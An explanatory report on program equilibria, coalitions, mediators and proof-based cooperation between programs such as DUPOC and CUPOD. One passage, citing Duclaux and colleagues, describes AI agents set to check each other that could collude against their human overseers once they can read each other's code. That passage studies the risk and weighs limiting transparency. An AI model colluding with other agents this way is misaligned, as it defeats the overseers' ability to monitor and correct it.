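In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter requirement. Strategies form a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. A coalition can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is also an ordinary one.

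Many base games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have no strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player gains by defecting alone from mutual cooperation, and both gain by switching together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

In a program game, a player's program can read the other programs and act differently when they change, even if its own code stays the same. Two CliqueBots are a strong equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma because they are a program equilibrium and no outcome gives both players more than 3. Two programs that always defect are not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to CliqueBots. Similarly, if two players divide 10 units and can use lotteries, only agreements that use the whole sum can be strong equilibria, because otherwise both players could gain by switching to an agreement that shares the rest.

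The four all-or-nothing programs in the public goods game are also a strong equilibrium. If three players abandoned these programs together, the fourth would stop contributing, and the three could average at most 1.5 instead of 2.

The *core* is a related idea about payoffs instead of strategies. An outcome is in the core if no coalition, acting on its own, could guarantee each of its members more. An outcome outside the core cannot result from a strong equilibrium of the program game, because some coalition could get more whatever programs the other players chose.

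### Dividing 9 units by majority

Suppose three players each name a division of 9 units. If at least two name the same division, it takes effect, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Any two players can therefore divide the 9 units between them.

The players could agree on (3, 3, 3) by each submitting a program that names this division if all three texts match. If one player's text differs, the other two programs give their own players 4.5 units each. A player who deviates alone gets 0 instead of 3, so this is a program equilibrium.

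But if players 1 and 2 both submit "always name (4.5, 4.5, 0)", each gains 1.5. For any other division, there is also a pair that can do better. The three players' shares add up to at most 9. Adding the totals of the three possible pairs counts every share twice, so the sum is at most 18, and at least one pair has 6 or less. That pair can take 9 instead and make both its members better off, so the core of this game is empty. The same argument applies to average payoffs, so a lottery does not help.

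The pair's new agreement is no more stable than the old one. Player 3 can offer player 1 the division (5, 0, 4), player 2 can then offer player 3 the division (0, 4, 5), and so on without end.

Player 3's program can read exactly what the other two will do, but it cannot punish them. Two votes decide the outcome, so players 1 and 2 get 4.5 each no matter what player 3's program names.

Elections can have the same problem. In an example from *Mediators and Truthful Voting* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2020), five people vote on four options, and the option with the most votes wins. Option *a* wins with two votes, while the other three voters each back a different option. If those three all vote for *b* instead, *b* wins, and the two who voted for *a* cannot prevent it.

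### Tempting a member of the pair

Player 3's program cannot punish the pair, but it can give one of them a reason to betray the other. Suppose it names (6, 0, 3) whenever players 1 and 2 have both changed their programs. Player 1 could agree to take 4.5, secretly submit a program that names (6, 0, 3), and get 6. Player 2's program could detect the betrayal but would be outvoted. To keep player 1 loyal, player 2 would have to offer at least 6 and would be left with no more than the original 3.

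Each of the three original programs could contain an offer like this to one of the other two players. Any deviation that benefits a pair would then be open to betrayal by one of its members. The equal division would therefore be a *coalition-proof* equilibrium, a weaker concept from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston. It requires only that no coalition has a profitable deviation that is secure against further deviations within the coalition.

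The temptation fails if players 1 and 2 can first make a binding agreement with each other, for example by having one trusted person submit both programs.

All three players could also bind themselves in advance. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), players in a many-player prisoner's dilemma sign contracts that reduce their own payoffs for less cooperative choices, which makes joint cooperation a strong equilibrium. In the majority game, each player could promise to give up 2 units for naming anything except the equal division. A pair that took all 9 would then keep only 5, less than the 6 it would get from the equal division. But a player who expects to be in the winning pair has little reason to sign.

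### When outsiders can punish

The excluded player has more power in a game that *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* takes from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston. Players 1 and 2 each choose left or right, and player 3 chooses up or down.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses up | Player 3 chooses down |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
| One left, one right | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |
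| Both right | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |

Suppose the players agree on right, right and up, for payoffs of (0, 0, 10). This is an equilibrium of the base game, but not a strong one, because players 1 and 2 can both switch to left and get 1 each.

Player 3 can prevent this with the program "choose up if the other two programs are the agreed ones; otherwise choose down". If players 1 and 2 change their programs, they get at most −1 each. Player 3 already gets the highest payoff in the game, so it would not join any coalition. The agreement is therefore a strong equilibrium of the program game.

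Aumann also expected outsiders to respond to a coalition. In a passage that Peleg and Procaccia quote, he wrote that the coalition's glory "would be short-lived indeed". He was thinking of games that go on indefinitely, in which outsiders can retaliate later, but programs can retaliate in the same round.

The threat to choose down works because player 3 does not need to know which actions the pair has chosen. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1994) describes a game in which player 3 does need to know. Three players each choose heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 get 1 each if all three choices match and −1 otherwise, while player 3 wants to avoid a match. If player 3 always chooses heads, the pair can choose heads too. If player 3 tosses a coin, the pair can still average 0 by both choosing the same side. Player 3 must see their choices first to be sure of holding them to −1.

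Reading the other players' programs may not be enough for player 3, because those programs can also read player 3's. If player 1's program runs player 3's to copy its choice, and player 3's runs player 1's to do the opposite, neither program ever finishes.

### A mediator who acts for those who ask

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, try to protect agreements from coalitions by adding a mediator to the base game. Each player can either let the mediator choose their action or choose it themselves. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for every possible group of players who delegate to it, and it always does so. It cannot force anyone to delegate, and it cannot change the rules of the game.

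Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. With the payoffs used earlier in this report, the game becomes:

| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
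| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players delegate to the mediator, neither can gain by withdrawing alone, and they cannot both gain by withdrawing together. Delegating is therefore a *strong mediated equilibrium*, meaning a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator.

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example with many players. Suppose ten people each have a job to run on one of two machines. The slow machine always delays its user by 1.1. The fast one delays each user by 1 if all ten use it, and by 0 otherwise. Everyone prefers the fast machine whatever the others do, so all ten use it and each has a delay of 1.

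If all ten delegate, the mediator picks one at random for the slow machine, and the average cost falls to 0.11. If anyone refuses, the mediator sends all the jobs it controls to the fast machine. A player who refuses alone then has a cost of at least 1. If five refuse together, one of them has to use the slow machine to keep the fast one's cost at zero, so their average cost is at least 0.22. No coalition can make all its members better off by refusing.

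### When the mediator can succeed

According to Tennenholtz, every symmetric game with a non-empty core has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is symmetric if all players have the same options and their payoffs depend on what they choose, not on who they are.

If only coalitions of up to k players can form, a symmetric game with n players always has such an equilibrium when n is divisible by k! = 1 × 2 × … × k. Otherwise it may not have one. Tennenholtz notes that the Israeli parliament has 120 = 5! members, so in any symmetric game among its members, a mediator could protect an agreement from coalitions of up to five.

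A symmetric game with four players shows why divisibility matters. Suppose the highest possible total is 12, and the players agree to take 3 each on average. If one pair could secure an average total of more than 6 whatever the other pair did, then by symmetry the other pair could too, and together they would get more than 12, which is impossible. The mediator can therefore find a lottery over the remaining pair's actions that holds a deviating pair to an average total of at most 6, so its members cannot both get more than 3.

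A three-player game has no second pair to set this limit. In the majority game, two players can secure all 9 units without the mediator, so the game has no strong mediated equilibrium.

Symmetry also matters, because Davis and colleagues show that if two jobs differ in size, even the best mediator may be unable to reach the lowest total cost. In one case, where costs rise in proportion to the load, the best mediated equilibrium has a total cost about 21% above the lowest possible. They consider only players who leave individually, not in groups.

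### Replacing the mediator with programs

Programs can do much of this without a mediator. Each program can contain the mediator's plan and compare its own text with the others to find out which players have adopted the plan. The players whose texts match then act like those who delegated to the mediator. In the example with the two machines, all ten programs would use a shared lottery to pick the job for the slow machine. If any text differed, the matching programs would all use the fast machine.

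A mediator's punishment is harder for programs to reproduce when it uses a lottery. A mediator can draw actions for several punishers without showing them to the deviators. If the punishers' programs read a shared random number, the deviators' programs can read it too and adapt. If each punisher draws separately, their actions may not be coordinated. The guarantee for symmetric games therefore carries over to programs only if the punishers share a secret source of randomness or do not need one.

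Programs also have information that Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator lacks, because that mediator learns who has refused to delegate but not what those players will do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* studies better-informed mediators, some of which can see the actions of players who act for themselves, as a router sees the traffic that passes through it. Such a mediator could protect player 3 in the game of heads or tails. A program that reads the pair's code can do nearly the same, but only if the pair's actions do not depend on the program's own.

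### Coalitions that can read each other's code

Code that helps outsiders detect a coalition can also help the coalition hold together. *Pay or Play* (2013) points out that a coalition is hard to form if its members have an incentive to betray each other. Conditional programs can remove that incentive.

Another game from *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* illustrates both effects. Players 1 and 2 play a prisoner's dilemma that also affects player 3:

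| Players 1 and 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both defect | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2, 2, 0 |
| Only one defects | 3 for the defector, 0 for the other two |

Player 3 can cancel the game, in which case everyone gets 0. In ordinary play, player 3 lets the game go ahead and the other two defect, so everyone gets 1. Players 1 and 2 would like to cooperate at player 3's expense, but each would betray the other.

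If players 1 and 2 can read each other's code, they can submit CliqueBots and get 2 each, while player 3 gets 0. But if player 3 can read their code too, it can submit a program that cancels the game unless both of the others always defect. This would reduce the pair's payoff to 0. Player 3 loses nothing by cancelling, since it would get 0 from their cooperation anyway.

Two CliqueBots and a player 3 who never cancels form a strong equilibrium of the program game. So do two programs that always defect and a player 3 who threatens to cancel. If players 1 and 2 submit CliqueBots while player 3 submits the threat, everyone gets 0, and being able to read each other's code does not determine which side gives in.

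The coalition has the advantage if the outsider cannot read the programs or has no useful response to them. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this in systems where AI agents are supposed to check each other. If each agent has an incentive to report the other, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation means colluding against their human overseers. The overseers are not players in this game, so they have no program that could punish the agents.

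The researchers varied how much each program learned about its opponent, from nothing to the opponent's exact code. In between, a program received only probabilities for which program it was facing. Greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain, and it led to more cooperation in a model of a population where successful programs spread. The researchers conclude that designers may need to limit what agents can learn about each other. Their experiments had only two players, so they did not test whether an outsider who could also read the code would deter collusion.

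Deterrence is more complicated in larger groups because the programs need a response to every coalition that might form. Three players can form only three pairs, but 20 players can form more than a million coalitions. In a symmetric game, the response may depend only on how many players deviated. In other games, it may depend on which players deviated, and the remaining programs must all identify the same ones.

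## Checking and punishing in games with many programs

To punish the right player, a program first has to work out what all the other programs will do. Oesterheld's simulating program predicts a single opponent by running that opponent's code. With several opponents, the simulations can multiply so fast that they never end.

### How simulations multiply

In the two-player version, each program acts without checking the other with a small probability ε, and each run starts at most one more. If there are n players and each program runs all n − 1 others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) new runs on average. With three players and ε = 0.05, that is 1.9, so the tenth level of simulation contains about 613 runs on average.

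Cooper and colleagues work out how likely such a process is to stop. For three players, let f(t) be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. A program stops at once with probability ε. Otherwise, both of the runs it starts have to end within t − 1 levels, so

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

As t grows, f(t) rises towards the smaller solution of f = ε + (1 − ε)f². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.05, the smaller one is 0.053, so a program has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

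The simulations are certain to end only if each run starts no more than one new run on average. This requires (n − 1)(1 − ε) ≤ 1, or

ε ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1).

The minimum ε is 1/2 for three players and 0.9 for eleven, and at these values the average number of runs is still infinite. A program with an ε of 0.9 acts without checking nine times out of ten, so it would rarely punish anyone.

### Checking one opponent at a time

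A program can avoid the problem by running just one opponent, chosen at random. This works in some games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma from Cooper and colleagues, a player who cooperates gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and a player who defects keeps 2. Each program runs one of the other two at random and copies its action.

Suppose player 1 defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that each of the others defects as a result. Player 2's program runs player 1's with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3's with the same probability, so

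p = q(1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Defecting gains player 1 q on average and costs 2p, so it does not pay if ε is at most 1/3.

The programs in this game can punish a defector without knowing who it is, because defecting hurts everyone else. They would need to know in the three-player game used earlier to explain minimax payoffs, because player 1 can only move 3 units between players 2 and 3. Everyone in that game gets 6 if players 2 and 3 each give 3 to everybody instead of taking 8. The table shows the payoffs if player 2 takes the 8.

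| Response of the other two | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 moves 3 from player 2 to player 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 takes 8 too | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both of these | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2 gets less than 6 only if both other players respond. But player 3 responds by taking the 8, as a defector does.

Suppose player 1's program runs player 3's and finds that it takes the 8. If player 3 defected first, player 1 should move 3 away from player 3. If player 3's program instead ran player 2's, found a defection and punished it, player 1 should move 3 away from player 2. Player 1 cannot tell from a single simulation which of these happened.

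If player 1's program checks each of the others half the time and punishes whoever it finds taking the 8, the two transfers cancel out on average, so player 2 gets about 8 by defecting. Checking player 2 more often does not solve the problem, because no checking probabilities deter both players. Cooper and colleagues show that to deter player 2, the probability of checking player 2 must exceed the probability of checking player 3 by at least 2/3. To deter player 3, the probability of checking player 3 must be the higher one by at least 2/3.

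### Simulating a repeated game

Cooper and colleagues' *correlated* program, used earlier for joint lotteries, checks every player's program and still finishes, because all the simulations stop together. Its *time step* is the number of entries on the shared list before the first one below ε. It runs every program, including itself, at each earlier time step by shortening the list. It then applies its policy to the history of actions from these simulations.

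Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The count is 3. Programs that receive the list without its first number have a count of 2, and those that receive it without its first two have a count of 1. Without its first three numbers, the list begins with 0.02, so programs that receive it have a count of 0 and act at once. Therefore, no chain of simulations is longer than 3.

In the three-player game, player 1 does nothing until someone takes the 8, and from then on moves 3 away from whoever took it first. Players 2 and 3 give until someone takes the 8, and then take it too. If player 2 instead submits "always take the 8", the history shows player 2 taking it at step 0 and player 3 only from step 1, so player 1's program correctly punishes player 2.

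Player 2 gets 11 if the count is 0, which happens 5% of the time, and 5 otherwise. Player 2 therefore averages 5.3, less than the 6 it would get by giving. The punishment deters player 2 as long as ε is below 1/6.

Player 2's program could instead wait for a later step before taking the 8. But a program cannot detect how many steps come after its own, or whether it is running in a simulation. If the count reaches the chosen step, it still has only a 5% chance of ending there, before the others can respond.

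This resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that a player's average payoff is ε times the player's total payoff in that repeated game. It follows that, if ε is small enough, their folk theorem holds for all payoffs that shared lotteries can produce and that are above the minimax.

The players could create the list themselves, much as they would a shared coin, by each writing a random string of bits into their program. But strings of a fixed length can generate only a limited number of lists, so the count has a maximum. A program with that count could defect safely, because it could not be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long strings, finding the maximum would take too much computation to be worthwhile, but they leave this for future work.

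### When each program has its own random numbers

If there is no shared list, each program can draw a private one and use it in all the simulations it starts. These *uncorrelated* programs still finish, but their counts differ and their simulations may produce different histories, so one program may punish a player while another does not.

This does not matter if payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. The average payoff then depends on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions coincide. In the three-player game, each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by 3, whether or not the other punisher acts. If player 2 defects with probability q, each of the others detects it with probability at least q(1 − ε). On average, player 2 therefore gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so player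 2 is again worse off defecting if ε is below 1/6.

Cooper and colleagues prove that in all games with such payoffs, uncorrelated programs can sustain any payoffs that independent lotteries can produce, provided every player gets more than their minimax payoff. The public goods game in which every contribution doubles also has such payoffs, because a contribution returns the same amount regardless of how many others contribute.

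Other games are harder. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects gets 14, and those who cooperate get 0. If all three defect, the third gets nothing.
- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. One lawyer alone cannot stop a defector.

Two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can sustain 10 each. Correlated programs can too.

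Uncorrelated programs cannot do this. Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects whenever the number just after the one that ended its count is below 3/4. Each other pirate's program uses its own private list for all its simulations, and removing numbers from the start of that list never removes the number that decides whether pirate 1 defects. Pirate 1 therefore defects either at every step of that program's simulations or at none. Pirate 1 actually defects 3/4 of the time, and each of the others detects a defection 3/4 of the time, but these events are independent.

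With probability 9/16, both of the others hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, for an average of 13. The overall average is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

In some games, a program can deter cheating by running the other player's program more than once before acting. Suppose player 1 has 3 units and can keep them or send them to player 2. If player 1 sends them, they double to 6, and player 2 either keeps all 6 or returns 4. Player 1 could submit a program that runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if it returns 4. But if player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = 1/4 this is 2.25, more than the 2 that player 2 gets by always returning 4. If player 1's program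 instead runs player 2's twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and requires 4 back both times, the average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2.

No such refinement helps the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove this for all programs that use other players' code only by running it and never punish by refusing to halt. Such a program can detect a change in another program's behaviour at a given depth of simulation only if it simulates at least one level deeper.

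Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's simulations reach at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever they reach depth t. Defecting in return would not deter this, because pirate 1 would still average at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. The others therefore have to hire lawyers, which works only if pirate 2's simulations reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect at depth t + 1, and deterring that would require pirate 1's simulations to reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the definition of t. Without shared randomness, the folk theorem therefore fails for programs that rely on simulation alone.

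### Proving that the whole group will cooperate

A program can also look for a proof about the group without running anyone's code. The simplest rule is "cooperate if it is provable that all the others will; otherwise defect". If every program follows this rule, a proof that they all cooperate would make them all cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, this implication is enough for them all to cooperate.

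Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) replaces Löb's theorem with a simpler lemma by James Payor. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean that x has a proof. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) calls a group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group will cooperate if there is a proof that it will.

By Payor's lemma, if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. Applied to cooperation, this means that a group will cooperate if a proof that it is trustworthy would be enough to make it cooperate.

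The proof uses two rules. Anything provable is also provably provable, and if both "A implies B" and A are provable, so is B. It has six steps:

1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is a proof that it is trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. By steps 2 and 3, a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, so the group is trustworthy.
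5. □(□x → x). Step 4 is itself proved, so there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.
6. x. By steps 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

To satisfy the assumption, each player submits the program "cooperate if it is provable that the group is trustworthy; otherwise defect". By Critch's count, the argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The programs may use different proof systems, as long as each system includes ordinary arithmetic and a statement counts as proved only if every system can prove it.

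Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) describes further designs. In one, each program cooperates if it can prove that its provable cooperation would lead all the others to cooperate. In another, the programs agree on a shared process, which activates only if it can prove that activating will make every program cooperate. Each program then only needs to check that the process activates. This simplifies the logic, but Payor warns that a central process is open to manipulation if nobody verifies it reliably.

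### Opaque code, cost and faulty members

As with two players, simulation works on code that is too opaque for proofs, such as a large neural network. Even ordinary code is hard to analyse. According to *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, the best programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was unreliable. The next tournament let programs simulate each other safely. Lin and colleagues suggest a third method, in which a language model reads the code and judges what it will do. This needs no formal proof, but the judgement can be wrong.

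Researchers disagree about how much computation simulation requires. Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that proofs are much more efficient, because nested simulations can exhaust a computer's memory and nested arguments do not. If correlated programs repeat every simulation, each program would start about 275 billion runs with three players and a count of 19, the average for ε = 0.05. Only 57 of these runs are different, three for each earlier step. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, provided the policies run quickly.

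The amount of computation a proof search needs is less certain. Critch (2016) proved that programs with limited resources can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other. But finding a general method for calculating how long the proofs must be is an open problem, according to Critch and colleagues. Critch has only sketched a version of Payor's lemma with limited proof lengths.

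Proofs can also fail for reasons unrelated to how much computation they need. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) points out that a small difference between two programs' axioms can prevent cooperation based on Löb's theorem, even if both programs assign a very high probability to both sets being sound. According to the post, Payor's lemma should adapt better to uncertainty. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) gives a probabilistic version of the lemma, although its author later called the framing of that post "somewhat confused".

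Programs that use different methods can still cooperate, at least in pairs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that Oesterheld's simulating program and DUPOC cooperate in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The simulating program cooperates if DUPOC does, and DUPOC can prove this from the simulating program's code.

If one member of a larger group always defects, programs that rely on Payor's lemma all defect too. Since x is then false, proving the group trustworthy would require proving that x has no proof, which a consistent proof system cannot do. A typo does not ruin the agreement, as it would with all-or-nothing programs. Payor suggests that a group with such a defector should raise the alarm and perhaps reorganise.

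The missing proof also does not identify the defector. Suppose players 2 and 3 in the three-player game take the 8 whenever they find no proof that the group is trustworthy, and player 1 has a fixed response for that case. If player 1 does nothing, either of the others can get 8 by defecting. If player 1 moves 3 from player 2 to player 3, player 2 has no reason to defect, but player 3 can get 11 by defecting. Simulating programs avoid this problem because their history shows who defected first.

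Programs that simulate others are more vulnerable to a program that never finishes, because a program that runs it never finishes either, while a proof search with a length limit always ends. Cooper and colleagues show that correlated programs still halt alongside one program of a different design if that program does not run itself, runs only finitely many others, and halts whenever they do. It must also pass on the shared list of random numbers with no more than a fixed number of entries removed, because supplying fresh random numbers could make the simulations multiply again.

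## Institutions that verify each other's rules

To model institutions that read each other's rules, Critch and colleagues use programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Two examples are DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Each considers only proofs of at most k characters about how the other program will act toward it.

CUPOD's choice can depend on the limit k. Even for a program that always defects, a proof that it will defect takes more than 10 characters, so CUPOD with a limit of 10 finds no proof and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. The results below are for large limits unless otherwise stated.

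If the proof system proves only true statements, each program has a guarantee:

- DUPOC is never exploited. It cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector.
- CUPOD never exploits. It defects only after proving that the other program will defect, so it never defects against a cooperator.

Two DUPOCs cooperate and get 3 each, while two CUPODs defect and get 1 each, even though CUPOD sounds like the friendlier program.

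### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

There is a simple argument that two DUPOCs will defect. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Such a proof would seem to have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. An endless proof cannot fit within any limit, so both searches should fail.

Almost everyone finds this convincing. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty across several talks. After five minutes of small-group discussion, about 95% guessed that the programs would defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, had earlier reported asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got it wrong at first or gave an invalid reason for the right answer.

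Löb's theorem allows a proof that doesn't retrace the two searches step by step. According to an article in Inference, Löb proved it to answer the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. *Open technical problem* explains this in terms of self-fulfilling prophecies: if reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it.

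Critch's bounded version of the theorem keeps track of the length of proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the limit k, such as "two DUPOCs with limit k cooperate", and let □ₖp(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. In its simplest form, the theorem states that if the system can prove

□ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large k,

then it can also prove p(k) itself for every k above some threshold. DUPOC meets the condition by design, since a short enough proof of cooperation is exactly what makes it cooperate.

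For two DUPOCs, the proof of the theorem goes roughly as follows:

1. Write a sentence Ψ that says "if Ψ has a short proof, both programs cooperate". Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a short proof, both cooperate, which is just what Ψ says. Ψ is therefore true.
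4. The first three steps are themselves a short proof of Ψ, so both programs do cooperate.

This argument covers all large limits, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular limit adds little more than the digits needed to write that limit. In binary, a billion takes 30 digits and a trillion takes 40. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once the limit is large enough.

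The same steps cannot show that two DUPOCs defect, because a DUPOC does not defect in response to a proof of defection. A CUPOD does, so the steps show that two CUPODs defect against each other.

Critch proves that two programs, which need not be identical, will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The programs can have different limits on proof length, but each must allow longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

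The search is still impractical, because Critch and colleagues' programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 100 characters already gives 10²⁰ strings of length ten. But the theorem holds whatever the order, so two programs could try the proof of their own cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. One of the paper's ten open problems is whether DUPOCs with a more realistic search can cooperate on an ordinary computer.

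### Programs that test a conditional

DUPOC asks what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues also define two programs that ask what follows from their own cooperation:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". Otherwise it defects.
- DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects". Otherwise it cooperates.

The table combines Critch and colleagues' results with those of Duclaux and colleagues. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the row program's action first.

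| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | Open | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | Open | C, C | D, D |
| **DIMCID** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

The bottom row corrects an error by Critch and colleagues. They meant DIMCID to defend itself against exploitation, and they reported that DIMCID and a program that always cooperates would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program once its limit is large enough.

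This happens because, in logic, the statement "if I cooperate, the other defects" is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate, so it amounts to "I defect or the other defects". Any proof that DIMCID defects therefore also proves the statement it is searching for, and finding that proof makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects whatever the other program does. Against an unconditional cooperator, DIMCID's owner gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

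CIMCIC's condition has the same loophole, but it is harmless. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove its condition, and finding that proof would make CIMCIC cooperate. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which cannot happen in a sound system.

DIMCID's behaviour also settles two other entries in the table. DUPOC and CIMCIC never cooperate with a defector, so both defect against DIMCID. The result for DUPOC had been one of the open problems.

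### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. But the system that checks their proofs might treat the two actions differently, for example if proofs about defection are longer than proofs about cooperation.

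Duclaux and colleagues specify a proof system that rules this out. It consists of the standard axioms of arithmetic and two symbols for the actions. One symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but the axioms leave open which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore always produces another valid proof of the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and the reverse.
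2. A search succeeds exactly when the swapped search does. Whatever DUPOC does against CUPOD, CUPOD therefore does the opposite against DUPOC.
3. One of them must cooperate while the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every limit, however small, as long as both programs have the same one. The second step could fail in a proof system that treats the actions differently.

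The result shows what the choice between the two programs is worth to a player:

| | Player 2 submits DUPOC | Player 2 submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits DUPOC** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Player 1 submits CUPOD** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

DUPOC is the better program whatever the other player submits. When both players submit it, each gets 3, compared with the 1 each gets in the base game when both choose the action that is always better for them.

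DUPOC also does well in larger populations. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations that started with random mixtures of eight programs. Programs with higher payoffs became more common over time. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. When two hostile programs were added, one of which defects only against DUPOC, the share ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5%. Critch and colleagues had asked for general conditions under which a population with DUPOCs would come to reward cooperation that others can verify. The simulations are encouraging but cover only a short list of programs.

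### Proving that a search has failed

The open entry in the table, CUPOD against CIMCIC, has three possible outcomes. If CIMCIC proves its condition, both cooperate. If CIMCIC doesn't but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC will defect, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

CIMCIC may defect simply because its own search has failed. To predict this, CUPOD needs a proof that the search failed, and such a proof can be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It cannot find a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. It therefore defects, so the statement it tried to prove is true, but no proof of it fits within the limit.

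How much longer such proofs have to be depends on an unsolved problem in logic. For any number n, the system can prove that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the length of this proof is at least n raised to some small positive power, but they don't know whether about n characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues show that about n characters are enough if either search succeeds when CUPOD plays against CIMCIC.

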